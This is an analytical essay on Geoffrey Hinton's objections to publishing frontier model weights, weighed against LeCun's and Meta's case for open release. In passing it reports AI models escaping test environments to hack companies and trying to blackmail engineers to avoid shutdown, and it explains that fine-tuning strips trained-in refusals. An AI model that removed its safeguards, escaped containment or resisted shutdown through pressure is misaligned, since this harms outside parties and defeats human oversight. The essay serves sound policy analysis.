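# Geoffrey Hinton's opposition to releasing the weights of frontier AI models

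## What open weights are, and what Hinton has said about them

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of research on neural networks, the learning systems behind nearly all of today's AI. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, an early learning network. In 1986 he proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence, which large language models such as ChatGPT now do on a vast scale. He left Google in May 2023, partly so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, according to *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024). He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

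Fortune (2026) describes a shift in Hinton's warnings from bad actors and the loss of human control, his main themes in 2023, towards mass unemployment and the economic system that would produce it. He has also pressed a narrower complaint. Some AI companies, including Meta, train a large model at great expense and then publish its weights for anyone to download, which Hinton thinks is a serious mistake.

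### Weights, fine-tuning and kinds of release

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. At the start of training the weights are close to random and the network's output is useless. The network makes a prediction, and a learning procedure measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous body of text. Programmers write only the code that tells a network how to learn, as Hinton explained in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, and the network then extracts its structure from the data. The code can be fairly short, and the weights contain what the developer paid for.

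Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Someone who has the weights trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical notes or working malware, and this adjusts the weights. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did because the model keeps most of what it has already learned. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers train that tendency into the same weights that hold everything else the model learned, so further training can overwrite it.

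A closed model runs on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Strictly speaking, open-source AI also requires the developer to release the code and information on the training data.

The stricter term, "open source", comes from ordinary software. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) recounts that the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s held that people should be free to run, study, modify and pass on a program, and that access to the source code was enough to make this possible. An AI model has more parts. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that software, data and learned weights can each be open or closed independently, so a developer that publishes only the weights may still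 call its model "open". The institute's own standard for openness includes the training data, since outsiders cannot properly test or reproduce the work without them.

People use the term "open source" loosely. Many applied it to Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's definition, objected that Meta's licence ruled out commercial reuse. Later open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, had less restrictive terms, and people working in AI quickly adopted them, as Young notes. Hinton himself said "open source" in his early remarks, though he was worried about the weights.

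### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A set of weights is a file. The weights of Mistral Large 3, a large French model, take up 680 GiB, and Kleinschmidt (2026) calculates in *Open vs. Closed Models* that storing them on Amazon's cloud costs about €14 a month. Running a model of that size costs much more because it needs several data-centre chips at once, but people can rent those by the hour. Once strangers have copied the file, the developer can only take down its own download page. The copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again.

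LLaMA was an early case. Meta offered the first version to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks somebody leaked the weights online. Meta released the weights of later versions publicly.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the company can log and filter requests, close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware, and fix a newly discovered flaw for all users overnight. Once people download the weights, they can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's logging, filters or accounts. If researchers find a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one. The only safeguards included in the download are those trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them.

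People who favour open weights describe the same facts with approval. Swift (2026), writing for universities in Times Higher Education, says open weights matter because they "change who is in control": a university that holds the file no longer rents access from a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers worry about this transfer of control, with Chinese open-weight models pushing advanced capabilities beyond the reach of any single company or government. The two camps largely agree about what a release does, but disagree about whether it is good and for which models.

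### What Hinton said between 2023 and 2025

Almost all of Hinton's statements on the subject are based on the concern that someone could take a large model that someone else paid to train, fine-tune it, and do harm with it. The harms he names vary from one occasion to the next, probably in part because the audiences and questions did, so their order is not good evidence that he was developing a theory.

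Hinton's least specific remarks in the series came in May 2023, after he gave a lecture at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. Tech Monitor reported him as saying that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things". He named no weapon and did not mention fine-tuning. He thought that if the technology was going to be dangerous, it might be better to leave it to a few large firms, ideally in several countries, which would work on controlling it as they built it. He also thought that opening everything up would quickly show how AI can go wrong. His remarks combined two worries, misuse by people with bad aims and loss of control to the systems themselves. He raised the second when he said he wanted developers to learn how their models might try to escape.

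He traded arguments with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that November. He made his best-known remark on the subject on 9 February 2024, at a conference of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He said that open-sourcing big models was like "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the chain of electronics shops, because bad actors could then fine-tune the models "for all sorts of bad things". Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he urged regulators to focus on closing off the models' "source code". He probably meant the weights, since a criminal would need them to fine-tune a model and the code would be of little use without them.

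In the same Toronto talk, Hinton said that slowing AI down was no longer feasible because there was too much money to be made from speeding it up, and that this was why he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. So by early 2024 he had given up on restraining the pace of development, yet he still thought governments could restrain the publication of model weights. He did not explain, at least in the published account, why the commercial pressure that ruled out a slowdown would not also rule out limits on publication. One possible answer is that only a handful of companies could then afford to train such models, so a regulator would have had few companies to oversee.

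In an August 2024 keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton called the publication of large models "crazy" and said that cyber criminals "grab those weights and fine-tune it" and could then commit terrible attacks. According to Buntz, training such a model could cost upwards of $100 million, far beyond the means of most crime syndicates, and people had already downloaded Meta's models hundreds of millions of times.

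The Nobel interview, recorded in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, is the best evidence for his view in this period, because the Nobel Prize organisation published a full transcript. Hinton distinguished short-term risks, where people are still in charge and misuse AI, from the longer-term risk that AI systems more intelligent than people may take over. He placed the release of weights among the short-term risks. He said AI was already helping criminals write better phishing messages, and it would soon be relatively easy to design "things like Covid", so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He said releasing the weights of a large model makes this much easier, because such a person can fine-tune it, and he again called the practice crazy.

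He gave no evidence in the interview for the forecast about viruses, which is a claim about what AI would soon make possible and needs its own support. He had already spoken of "deliberate pandemics" at Ai4 that summer. Buntz does not report him linking those to open weights there, but Hinton made the link in Stockholm.

The record of what Hinton said about open weights in April 2025 is thin. He gave a long interview to Brook Silva-Braga of CBS in Toronto, but CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* covers only his complaints about corporate lobbying and his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk of AI takeover, and doesn't mention weights. His remarks on weights come from PPC Land, a marketing trade site that quotes the interview at length but gets the year of his Nobel Prize wrong. According to the site, he objected to releases by companies like Meta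 and to OpenAI's newly announced plans for one. He compared the weights of a big model to fissile material, and said that once a company releases them "you've got rid of the main barrier" to using the technology. He meant the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a really big model. Sixteen months later he apparently made the same comparison again, in a different tense.

### The Ai4 panel of August 2026

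On 5 August 2026 Hinton returned to Ai4 to share a keynote with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created ImageNet, the image collection on which much of modern computer vision is based, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the teaching company Coursera and a former head of the Google Brain research team. The month before, the Chinese lab Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, a model that Swift places "within a whisker" of the best from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, and its full weights were free to download. The three speakers disagreed about open models, among other subjects, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*.

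*Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Ng accusing the leading labs of spreading fear in order to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Li thought the choice between open and closed was artificial. She observed that physicists publish their research on nuclear physics openly, while governments tightly control uranium. She meant her example to calm the argument, but it does not count against Hinton's position, since he had been asking all along for control of the weights, which correspond to the uranium.

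*The Human Context Advantage*, a blog post by Chase, a marketing director at the software company Vespa.ai who attended the keynote, gives the fullest account of what Hinton said about weights. Hinton began by distinguishing open source, which means publishing code so that others can inspect and improve it, from open weights, which means releasing the trained model. He had conflated the two in 2023. He said he had opposed open weights for years because they dramatically lowered the cost of using powerful models for harm. But he conceded that capable open-weight models already exist and that the barrier he used to worry about has largely disappeared.

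Reports differ on how much Hinton's view has changed. TechCrunch headlined its report "As AI safety concerns mount, three pioneers make the case for staying open", which implies that he now supports openness. Chase's account claims much less, but it paraphrases Hinton where his exact words matter, and it comes from a vendor whose post goes on to argue that "open versus closed" is the wrong question. Buntz's 2026 report quotes Hinton on regulation and on a new kind of computer worm that finds fresh security flaws as it spreads, but not on weights. WAV Group, a consultancy whose author was also in the room, quotes him as saying, "It should be clear by now that we don't all agree."

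Hinton most likely qualified his view. He seems to have accepted that nobody can now prevent the release of capable models, because it has already happened. He could accept this and still think that every one of those releases was a mistake. He doesn't call them harmless or recommend the next one in any of these accounts. It is also unclear from them whether he would still forbid the publication of some future model much stronger than Kimi K3, which is the most important question for policy.

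According to WAV Group, he did tell the audience that companies should at minimum have to test powerful systems before releasing them and disclose the results to government. He seems to have meant this for AI systems in general. Testing before release would matter most for open weights, because the publisher can't withdraw them if a problem appears later, as the developer of a closed model can.

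## Hinton's argument and its place in his policy views

Hinton comes closest to a full argument for keeping model weights closed when he compares them to fissile material. He made the comparison in a few sentences in the April 2025 CBS interview. OfficeChai, an Indian news site, quotes a fuller version, apparently from the summer of 2026, but doesn't name the interview it comes from.

### The fissile material argument

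Hinton compares releasing model weights to nuclear proliferation. He argues that small states lack atomic bombs because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, is so expensive to make, and that a state that obtained the material would find the rest of the job much easier. He thinks the equivalent in AI is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks. Training one costs $100 million to $1 billion by his estimate, which few criminals or terrorists can afford. If a company releases the weights, they can fine-tune the finished model for harm at a small fraction of that cost. Release therefore removes what Hinton calls "our main constraint on bad actors".

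This argument is more careful than his Radio Shack remark, which likened a released model to a finished weapon. Here he treats the model as only the expensive ingredient, which someone still has to turn into something dangerous.

Hinton gives no price for the fine-tuning. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $100,000. A group that also had to train the model would spend $100.1 million at the low end of Hinton's range, so a free download makes a harmful model about a thousand times cheaper. At the high end, it is about ten thousand times cheaper. Even if fine-tuning cost $1 million, the download would still make the model about a hundred times cheaper at the low end and a thousand times cheaper at the high end.

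Hinton gave an example of who might benefit from released weights on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he imagines a small cult that raises "a few million dollars" and uses AI to design a set of viruses. If the cult had $3 million, it could pay for 3% of the cheapest model in Hinton's range. If the weights were already online, it could spend $100,000 on fine-tuning and have $2.9 million left.

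The argument gets weaker when "everything else" is expensive. If the laboratory work for an attack costs $3 million, free weights cut the total from about $103 million to $3.1 million, a factor of 33. If the laboratory work costs $50 million, the total falls only from about $150 million to $50 million, and a small cult can't afford it either way. So the cost argument is strongest for harms that require little besides the model, such as phishing. Hinton thinks this is becoming true of viruses too. He told the podcast that someone who knows only a little molecular biology can now create new viruses relatively cheaply with AI. The price of training a model is not evidence for that claim, which is about biology.

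Comparing a download to training from scratch is also a problem, since hardly any criminal would do the latter. Without the new release, a criminal would probably use an older open-weight model, or pay for a closed one and try to get round its safeguards. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do, and Hinton's figures don't measure that.

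Hinton has described another way around the cost barrier. In July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he explained distillation, in which a smaller network learns to perform almost as well as a large one by mimicking its predictions. He said DeepSeek's models were probably made this way. So others can copy some of a model's abilities from the answers its developer sells, even if the developer never publishes the weights. Uranium differs in this respect, because nobody can make a bomb from the electricity a reactor produces. But distillation takes more money and skill than downloading weights, so keeping weights closed would still hinder a cult more than a rival company.

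### How far the comparison holds

Hinton's comparison understates the problem in one respect. A kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb, but any number of people can download a complete copy of a model's weights, and the publisher still has them.

The comparison also moves from small states to small groups, which can be harder to deter. When Steven Bartlett asked on The Diary of a CEO whether a hostile government might fund the making of a virus, Hinton thought it could, but that it would worry about retaliation and about the virus spreading to its own people. A cult that wants to destroy the world would have neither worry. If threats can't restrain such a group, it is more important to keep the ingredients from it, so on this point Hinton's case for restricting access is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

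Hinton's comparison of model weights to fissile material makes his case look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the benefits to defenders. Enriched uranium can't protect anyone from an atomic bomb, but a security team can fine-tune the same weights a criminal would use and have the model find flaws in the team's software before the criminal does. Whether a release makes people less safe depends partly on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from it.

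Hinton himself distinguished AI from nuclear weapons on One Decision, after Dearlove suggested a global disarmament treaty for AI. Hinton didn't think such a treaty could work. He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, and recalled that an attempt to use atom bombs for fracking in Colorado "didn't work out too well". AI, he said, is mostly very good and will do wonderful things in healthcare and education. He said it is also much harder to monitor, because a country would need access to all of another country's servers, which no country would allow.

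Hinton made both points to explain why nobody will stop the development of AI, and he didn't apply either to weights. Monitoring is much less of a problem if the aim is to prevent publication. A laboratory can train a model in secret, but a public release has to be easy to find. The benefits are harder to reconcile with his position. He could correctly reply that patients and pupils can get most of them through a closed service, but some people would lose out.

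Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, admits this more readily than Hinton does. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he too compares open weights to a bomb that a company gives away with no sure way to defuse it. Yet he thinks open projects are the only way AI will become accessible in the developing world. He would worry less if chips had built-in kill switches, or if developers could stop people from stripping the safeguards out of a model. Lessig's objection therefore depends on the state of the technology. Hinton's may too, but he hasn't said what would satisfy him.

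Fei-Fei Li's uranium example from the August 2026 panel suggests a way to restrict weights without restricting research. Developers could keep publishing papers, code and training methods, and withhold only the trained model. An opponent could reply that weights are partly like the science and partly like the uranium, because researchers studying why a model behaves as it does often need to examine its weights, while few physicists need enriched uranium. In Buntz's account, Li didn't say which she thought weights were more like, but she said that the picture was "much more nuanced than the words open versus closed".

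Her example also suggests a middle course, since governments license reactors and laboratories to hold uranium, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. For AI, this would mean giving weights only to vetted researchers. Meta tried something like it with the first LLaMA, and the weights leaked within weeks. Inspectors would not catch such a leak by looking for missing material, because copying a model leaves the original file in place. Li's example therefore supports Hinton on the principle but makes control look easier than it is.

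### "Too late now"

In the interview OfficeChai quotes, Hinton also concedes that it is "too late now". This fits the concession Chase heard him make at Ai4.

If he means the models that are already out, he is right, because no law can recall Kimi K3. That doesn't make it too late for models that nobody has trained yet. Five countries had tested atomic bombs by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and governments still thought it worth keeping the number down. There is arguably more reason to keep trying with weights, because the next frontier model may be able to do things that no released model can, whereas a sixth nuclear state gets roughly what the other five have.

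A rule against releasing weights would probably work only until someone else released an equally capable model. That might well be a Chinese company such as Moonshot, which could keep publishing its weights even if an American or Canadian law stopped companies in those countries from doing so.

Hinton doesn't seem to have set out a rule for later models, but others have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) starts from the same facts about release and fine-tuning as he does, and proposes tiers of release in which developers can release a model more openly if they demonstrate that it is safer. The scheme would allow most releases and focus on the few models that might be dangerous.

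Some companies that publish weights accept much of Hinton's argument. Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) soon after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company agrees that release is irreversible and that misuse is a real risk. It proposes to test each model, release in stages so that defenders have time to prepare, and choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It is also researching whether a developer can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If that works, a developer could publish a strong model without the abilities that worry Hinton. But under this plan the company judges its own models and has a commercial interest in the result, whereas Hinton wants governments to see the test results.

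### Regulation, with or without a slowdown

Hinton had not signed the letter calling for a pause, and in February 2024 he proposed restricting weights instead. According to Balakrishnan and McIntyre, he wanted a "huge effort" to protect the technology from bad actors and to train AI to be more benevolent. Restricting weights suited that position because a company could comply and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

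Hinton did not oppose open letters in general. He signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which called for making that risk a global priority but didn't prescribe any policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the heads of the leading AI laboratories among the other signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

Hinton later moved closer to the people who wanted to stop AI development. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that he signed a statement in favour of prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025. Three months earlier, he had told One Decision that there was no chance of stopping the development of AI. The two positions are just about compatible, since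 the statement covers only superintelligence and a person can ask for a ban without expecting to get it. But after October 2025 it is hard to describe restricting weights as his substitute for slowing down, because he had also signed a call for a ban.

Hinton's general case for regulation is that companies have a legal duty to maximise profits, which he said on The Diary of a CEO isn't what anyone should want from the people developing AI. He wants strong rules under which a company can make money only by doing things that are good for people in general. He was glad that Europe had some regulations, but complained that they exempt military uses and aren't designed for most of the threats from AI.

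At Ai4 in 2026, Hinton rejected the idea that development is the accelerator and regulation the brake. "Regulation is like the steering wheel", he said, in Buntz's report. The metaphor suits a rule on weights when applied to a laboratory that already keeps its models closed, since the rule would not slow its training. It would probably slow a start-up or university that builds on downloaded models.

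California's SB 1047 would have put much of this into law. In August 2024 Hinton wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill, together with Lessig and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bottom of Hinton's range. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent it, but the bill did not forbid them from releasing weights.

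This duty was difficult for open-weight developers because it extended to versions of the model that other people had fine-tuned cheaply. Those people would have taken on a developer's duties themselves only if they had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Before publishing weights, a company like Meta would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with them for a few thousand dollars. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but legislators limited this to copies under the developer's control, because nobody can shut down a stranger's copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Hinton's support for it suggests that he would accept less than the outright ban his language often implies.

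### The call for an international body

Hinton has also asked for international oversight. He co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in Science that the University of Oxford (2024) publicised ahead of an AI safety summit that May. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of international meetings of scientists, lists him as a signatory of its Beijing and Venice statements. In September 2024 the scientists proposed an international body that would get states to adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires" (Fortune, 2024). Registration could matter a good deal for open weights, since a government would learn that a model existed while there was still time to examine it.

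On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in another open letter. They wanted an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, which means keeping them inside secure test environments. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would set industry-wide standards and keep a register of serious incidents. A month earlier six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had signed a voluntary accord at the White House with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists thought voluntary commitments were inadequate.

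They were reacting to hacking incidents involving AI models that summer. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (The Canadian Press, 2026) adds that Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had hacked other companies.

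None of these three news reports mentions open weights. Most of the incidents they describe began in the developers' own tests, and a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented those. Still, the Canadian Press quotes the scientists as wanting "airgapping", or disconnection from the internet, for cyber-capable models in the short term, and this would affect open models. A developer can disconnect its own computers, but once it has published the weights, anyone can run the model on a machine that is online. Enforcing this standard would therefore require forbidding developers from publishing the weights of such models while it applied, whether or not the signatories intended that.

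Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested something broader, which Riehl describes as an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the release of models as well as their testing. Its members would almost certainly have to consider the release of weights.

### Misuse and takeover

Hinton said on *The Diary of a CEO* that misuse accounts for most of AI's risks and all of the short-term ones, but that he talks mainly about AI takeover because so many people doubt it is real. His case against open weights is mainly about misuse. It depends at every step on a person with bad aims, and it would hold even if no AI system ever resisted human control.

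He proposes different remedies for the risk of AI takeover. Fortune reports that he wants developers to give AI a "maternal instinct", so that it would care for less powerful humans as a mother cares for a baby. On One Decision, he called for urgent research into making AI benevolent, which he said nobody knows how to do. He was hopeful that countries could work on this together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war. A laboratory could do this research whether or not it published its weights.

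Keeping weights closed may also be less useful against takeover than against misuse. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, but Hinton, who fears superintelligent systems most, told One Decision that a big off button wouldn't save anyone from one, because the system could persuade the people in charge of the button not to press it.

Hinton reasons about AI takeover and the release of weights in a similar way. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate of the risk of takeover was not grounded in science, Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him as saying, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't get a second chance with that model either. But people could survive a bad release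 and learn from it, so the argument from irreversibility is much weaker for weights.

Open weights could still make an AI takeover more likely if Hinton's remedy is the right one. He told One Decision that the only hope was for the people with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent AI systems that would "keep control of the malicious AIs made by the bad actors". Those people would have to stay ahead, and a laboratory that publishes its best model gives up its lead. Fine-tuning may be the bigger problem. If researchers learn to train benevolence into a model, it will presumably be stored in the weights, like the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can download the weights can already train away the refusals, and could do the same to benevolence unless it is much more durable.

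## The case for open release made by LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in 1987 and 1988, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio. LeCun says they are still good friends. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, on condition that the laboratory publish its work and release its code. In December 2024, he defended open models at length in an interview with Swisher (2024), *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source*. He made nearly the same case after leaving Meta, in a keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes the keynote.

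### LeCun's argument

LeCun's main concern is who controls information. He expects people to get nearly everything they know through AI assistants, which many already consult instead of primary sources. He told the UN audience that no assistant can be unbiased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all of them, those companies will influence everyone else's languages, values and political opinions. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason people want a diverse press. He told Swisher that any government outside the United States would find it "completely unacceptable" for three companies on the West Coast to supply its citizens' information.

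Most countries can't afford to train a first-rate model, but they can fine-tune a published one. LeCun's example of a neglected language is Breton, which his family spoke until his great-grandfather's generation and which about 30,000 people now use daily. An American company has little commercial reason to teach its assistant Breton, but a cultural association could do it with the weights and enough text. Hinton makes the same point about cost when he warns that a cult could fine-tune a published model.

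By December 2024 people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times, according to LeCun, and developers had published 85,000 projects derived from them. Many of these projects adapted Llama to languages spoken in places such as Senegal and India. Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers, though small firms also wanted access. Companies asked Meta to open the next version, and about 40 people, including Mark Zuckerberg, met for two hours a week over several months to discuss it. Zuckerberg decided in favour, and Meta published Llama 2 in the summer of 2023. Universities also benefit, because they can study and adapt models that they lack the computing power to train.

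LeCun also thinks open models are safer because there are "more eyeballs" on them. He compares them to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the internet. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a programmer can read Linux's source code, find a faulty line and offer everyone a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. LeCun told Swisher that Meta also withheld Llama's training data and most of its training code. Outsiders can still test a downloaded model much more thoroughly than one they reach through a company's service, so having more people examine a model probably does uncover more faults. But criminals can keep an uncorrected copy and continue to exploit its faults.

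LeCun thinks current AI systems are far from posing a danger of escaping human control. In 2024 he put human-level AI at least five or six years away, and probably more than ten. He said that asking how to make it safe now was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in the 1920s, before anyone had invented one. At the UN he said that large language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it, and can invent new things only in coding and mathematics. The coding exception is awkward for his argument because cyberattacks require coding, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face that summer did not need to understand the physical world.

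This part of LeCun's case doesn't answer Hinton's objection to open weights, which is mainly about misuse. Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, criticised LeCun for writing that people worried about AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", a sudden leap to superintelligence. Wright pointed out that someone could use AI to engineer a bioweapon or crash the financial system without such a leap.

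LeCun responds to concerns about misuse largely by saying that it hasn't happened. He told Swisher that people had "incredibly inflated" the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, and that he knew of nothing really bad that anyone had done with Meta's models in almost two years. He thought it ridiculous that OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous. At the UN he compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". The lack of disasters is good evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 were not very dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, and Hinton's warnings were mostly about the future.

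LeCun accepts regulation of products, such as a ban on mass face recognition in public places, but opposes regulation of research and development. He complained to Swisher that President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act would in effect make developers get a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. That was an exaggeration, since the order required reports and the Act imposes duties such as testing. He had a better case against California's SB 1047, because its duties extended to versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned. He thought rules of this kind would make open release too risky for any company and leave a few companies with closed models in control.

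### The exchanges with Hinton

In autumn 2023 LeCun asked on X whether open source could have prevented a takeover by Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," as quoted in Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*. He added mockingly that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, so it should all be OK. LeCun answered that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities" and that he did not see the relevance.

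LeCun was right that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits, but a designer's intentions don't limit what a criminal can do. He also didn't respond to the jibe about the good guys, although it mocked an argument he really makes.

LeCun makes this case in Apocrypha's *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), a video that splices together separate interviews with the two men. Its online transcript labels every answer as Hinton's, but the speaker here describes what "we" do at Meta, so he must be LeCun. He concedes that making the technology more available makes it more likely that people with bad intentions will use it. But he thinks every attack has a countermeasure that also uses AI, such as Meta's detection of hate speech, and that the good guys should make sure they have the better technology.

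The speaker, who must be Hinton because he calls LeCun by his first name, says they never resolved this argument because he asked LeCun whether Mark Zuckerberg was a good guy and LeCun said yes. Hinton disagrees, partly because Zuckerberg was "cozying up to Trump" and partly because of "the things that have gone on at Meta". The anecdote raises a serious objection, which is that it isn't enough for the good guys to have more resources if nobody can agree on who they are. It is also awkward for Hinton, since distrusting Zuckerberg is a reason not to want power concentrated in companies like Meta.

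Hinton replied more directly at the Ai4 panel in August 2026. Egypt Independent quotes him as saying that defenders may have more resources, but "the attacker only needs to be successful once". His point also applies to LeCun's claim, in HackerNoon's transcript of the March 2024 Lex Fridman podcast, that people are fundamentally good and that open AI would strengthen their goodness. Even if LeCun is right about almost everyone, this doesn't answer Hinton's concern about one crazy person.

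The two also argued about how much weight to give other experts. Hinton complained on X that LeCun, who considered the risk of AI takeover minuscule, must be giving great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of many equally qualified people. This is a fair objection to being nearly certain, but by the same reasoning Hinton should take LeCun's doubts seriously. The objection also concerns takeover, not the release of weights. By July 2025 Hinton had a stronger argument against LeCun's optimism. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that current models were already behaving worryingly, for example by trying to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown.

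### Concentration of power

Wright, who is undecided about open weights, calls LeCun's argument about concentrated power "pretty strong". Hinton hasn't replied to it at length, but his scattered remarks amount to a reply. In 2023 he thought it might be better to leave dangerous AI to a few large companies, ideally in several countries. In the Apocrypha video he says he relies on the researchers in such companies because only the people building a superintelligence can learn to control it, by running many small experiments as they go.

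Hinton doesn't extend this trust to the companies' owners. In the same video he says technology leaders care much more about short-term profits than about the future of humanity. In December 2025 he criticised Elon Musk and Zuckerberg for irresponsible behaviour (Sun, 2025, *Godfather of AI Criticizes Elon Musk for Irresponsible Behaviour in AI Sector*). He therefore looks to governments to control the companies. The Daily Beast quotes him as saying "the very least they could do" is to insist that big companies test their chatbots properly.

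Regulation addresses only part of LeCun's argument. A government can require a company to check that its chatbot doesn't encourage children to kill themselves, but it would struggle to make three chatbots represent the politics and culture of a hundred countries. Most governments also have little power over American companies. The US government has the most, but Hinton distrusts it, saying that Trump "clearly doesn't care at all about the future of humanity".

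Events have given LeCun some support. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 over security concerns. Anyone who depends on a closed American model can lose it through a decision in Washington, which can't happen with a model already on their own computers.

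Still, his argument doesn't show that developers should publish their most capable models. A country that wants an assistant with its own language and values needs a good open model, but a year-old one might be good enough. LeCun answers that people "will just use the best system that's around", so a second-best model wouldn't protect diversity. That is probably true of consumers, but less so of a government or school system that has its own reasons for choosing a model.

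Publishing weights also leaves a good deal of power with the publisher, which can decide not to publish the next model. LeCun's Project Tapestry is meant to avoid this. The partners would jointly train one large model on their own computers, keep their data to themselves and exchange only the model's weights. Groups from countries including India, Japan and Vietnam came to the project's first workshop in Paris in May 2026, along with the main hardware suppliers. LeCun had earlier tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role in such a scheme, but that "didn't quite fly".

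### Meta's reasons and what it has released

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He has since started a company that works on AI for dealing with the physical world. He still thinks open platforms are necessary and inevitable, whereas Meta's commitment to them has varied with its business interests.

Zuckerberg gave Meta's business reasons for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published in July 2024. Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build on phones, and he didn't want a rival to have the same control over Meta in AI. He also wrote that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away wouldn't undercut its revenue. LeCun made the same point about revenue to Swisher and added that outsiders had improved Llama in ways that Meta had lacked the ideas or staff to try. These are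 sound commercial reasons, but they are strongest for a company whose models trail the leaders', because a company with the best model would have much more to lose by publishing it.

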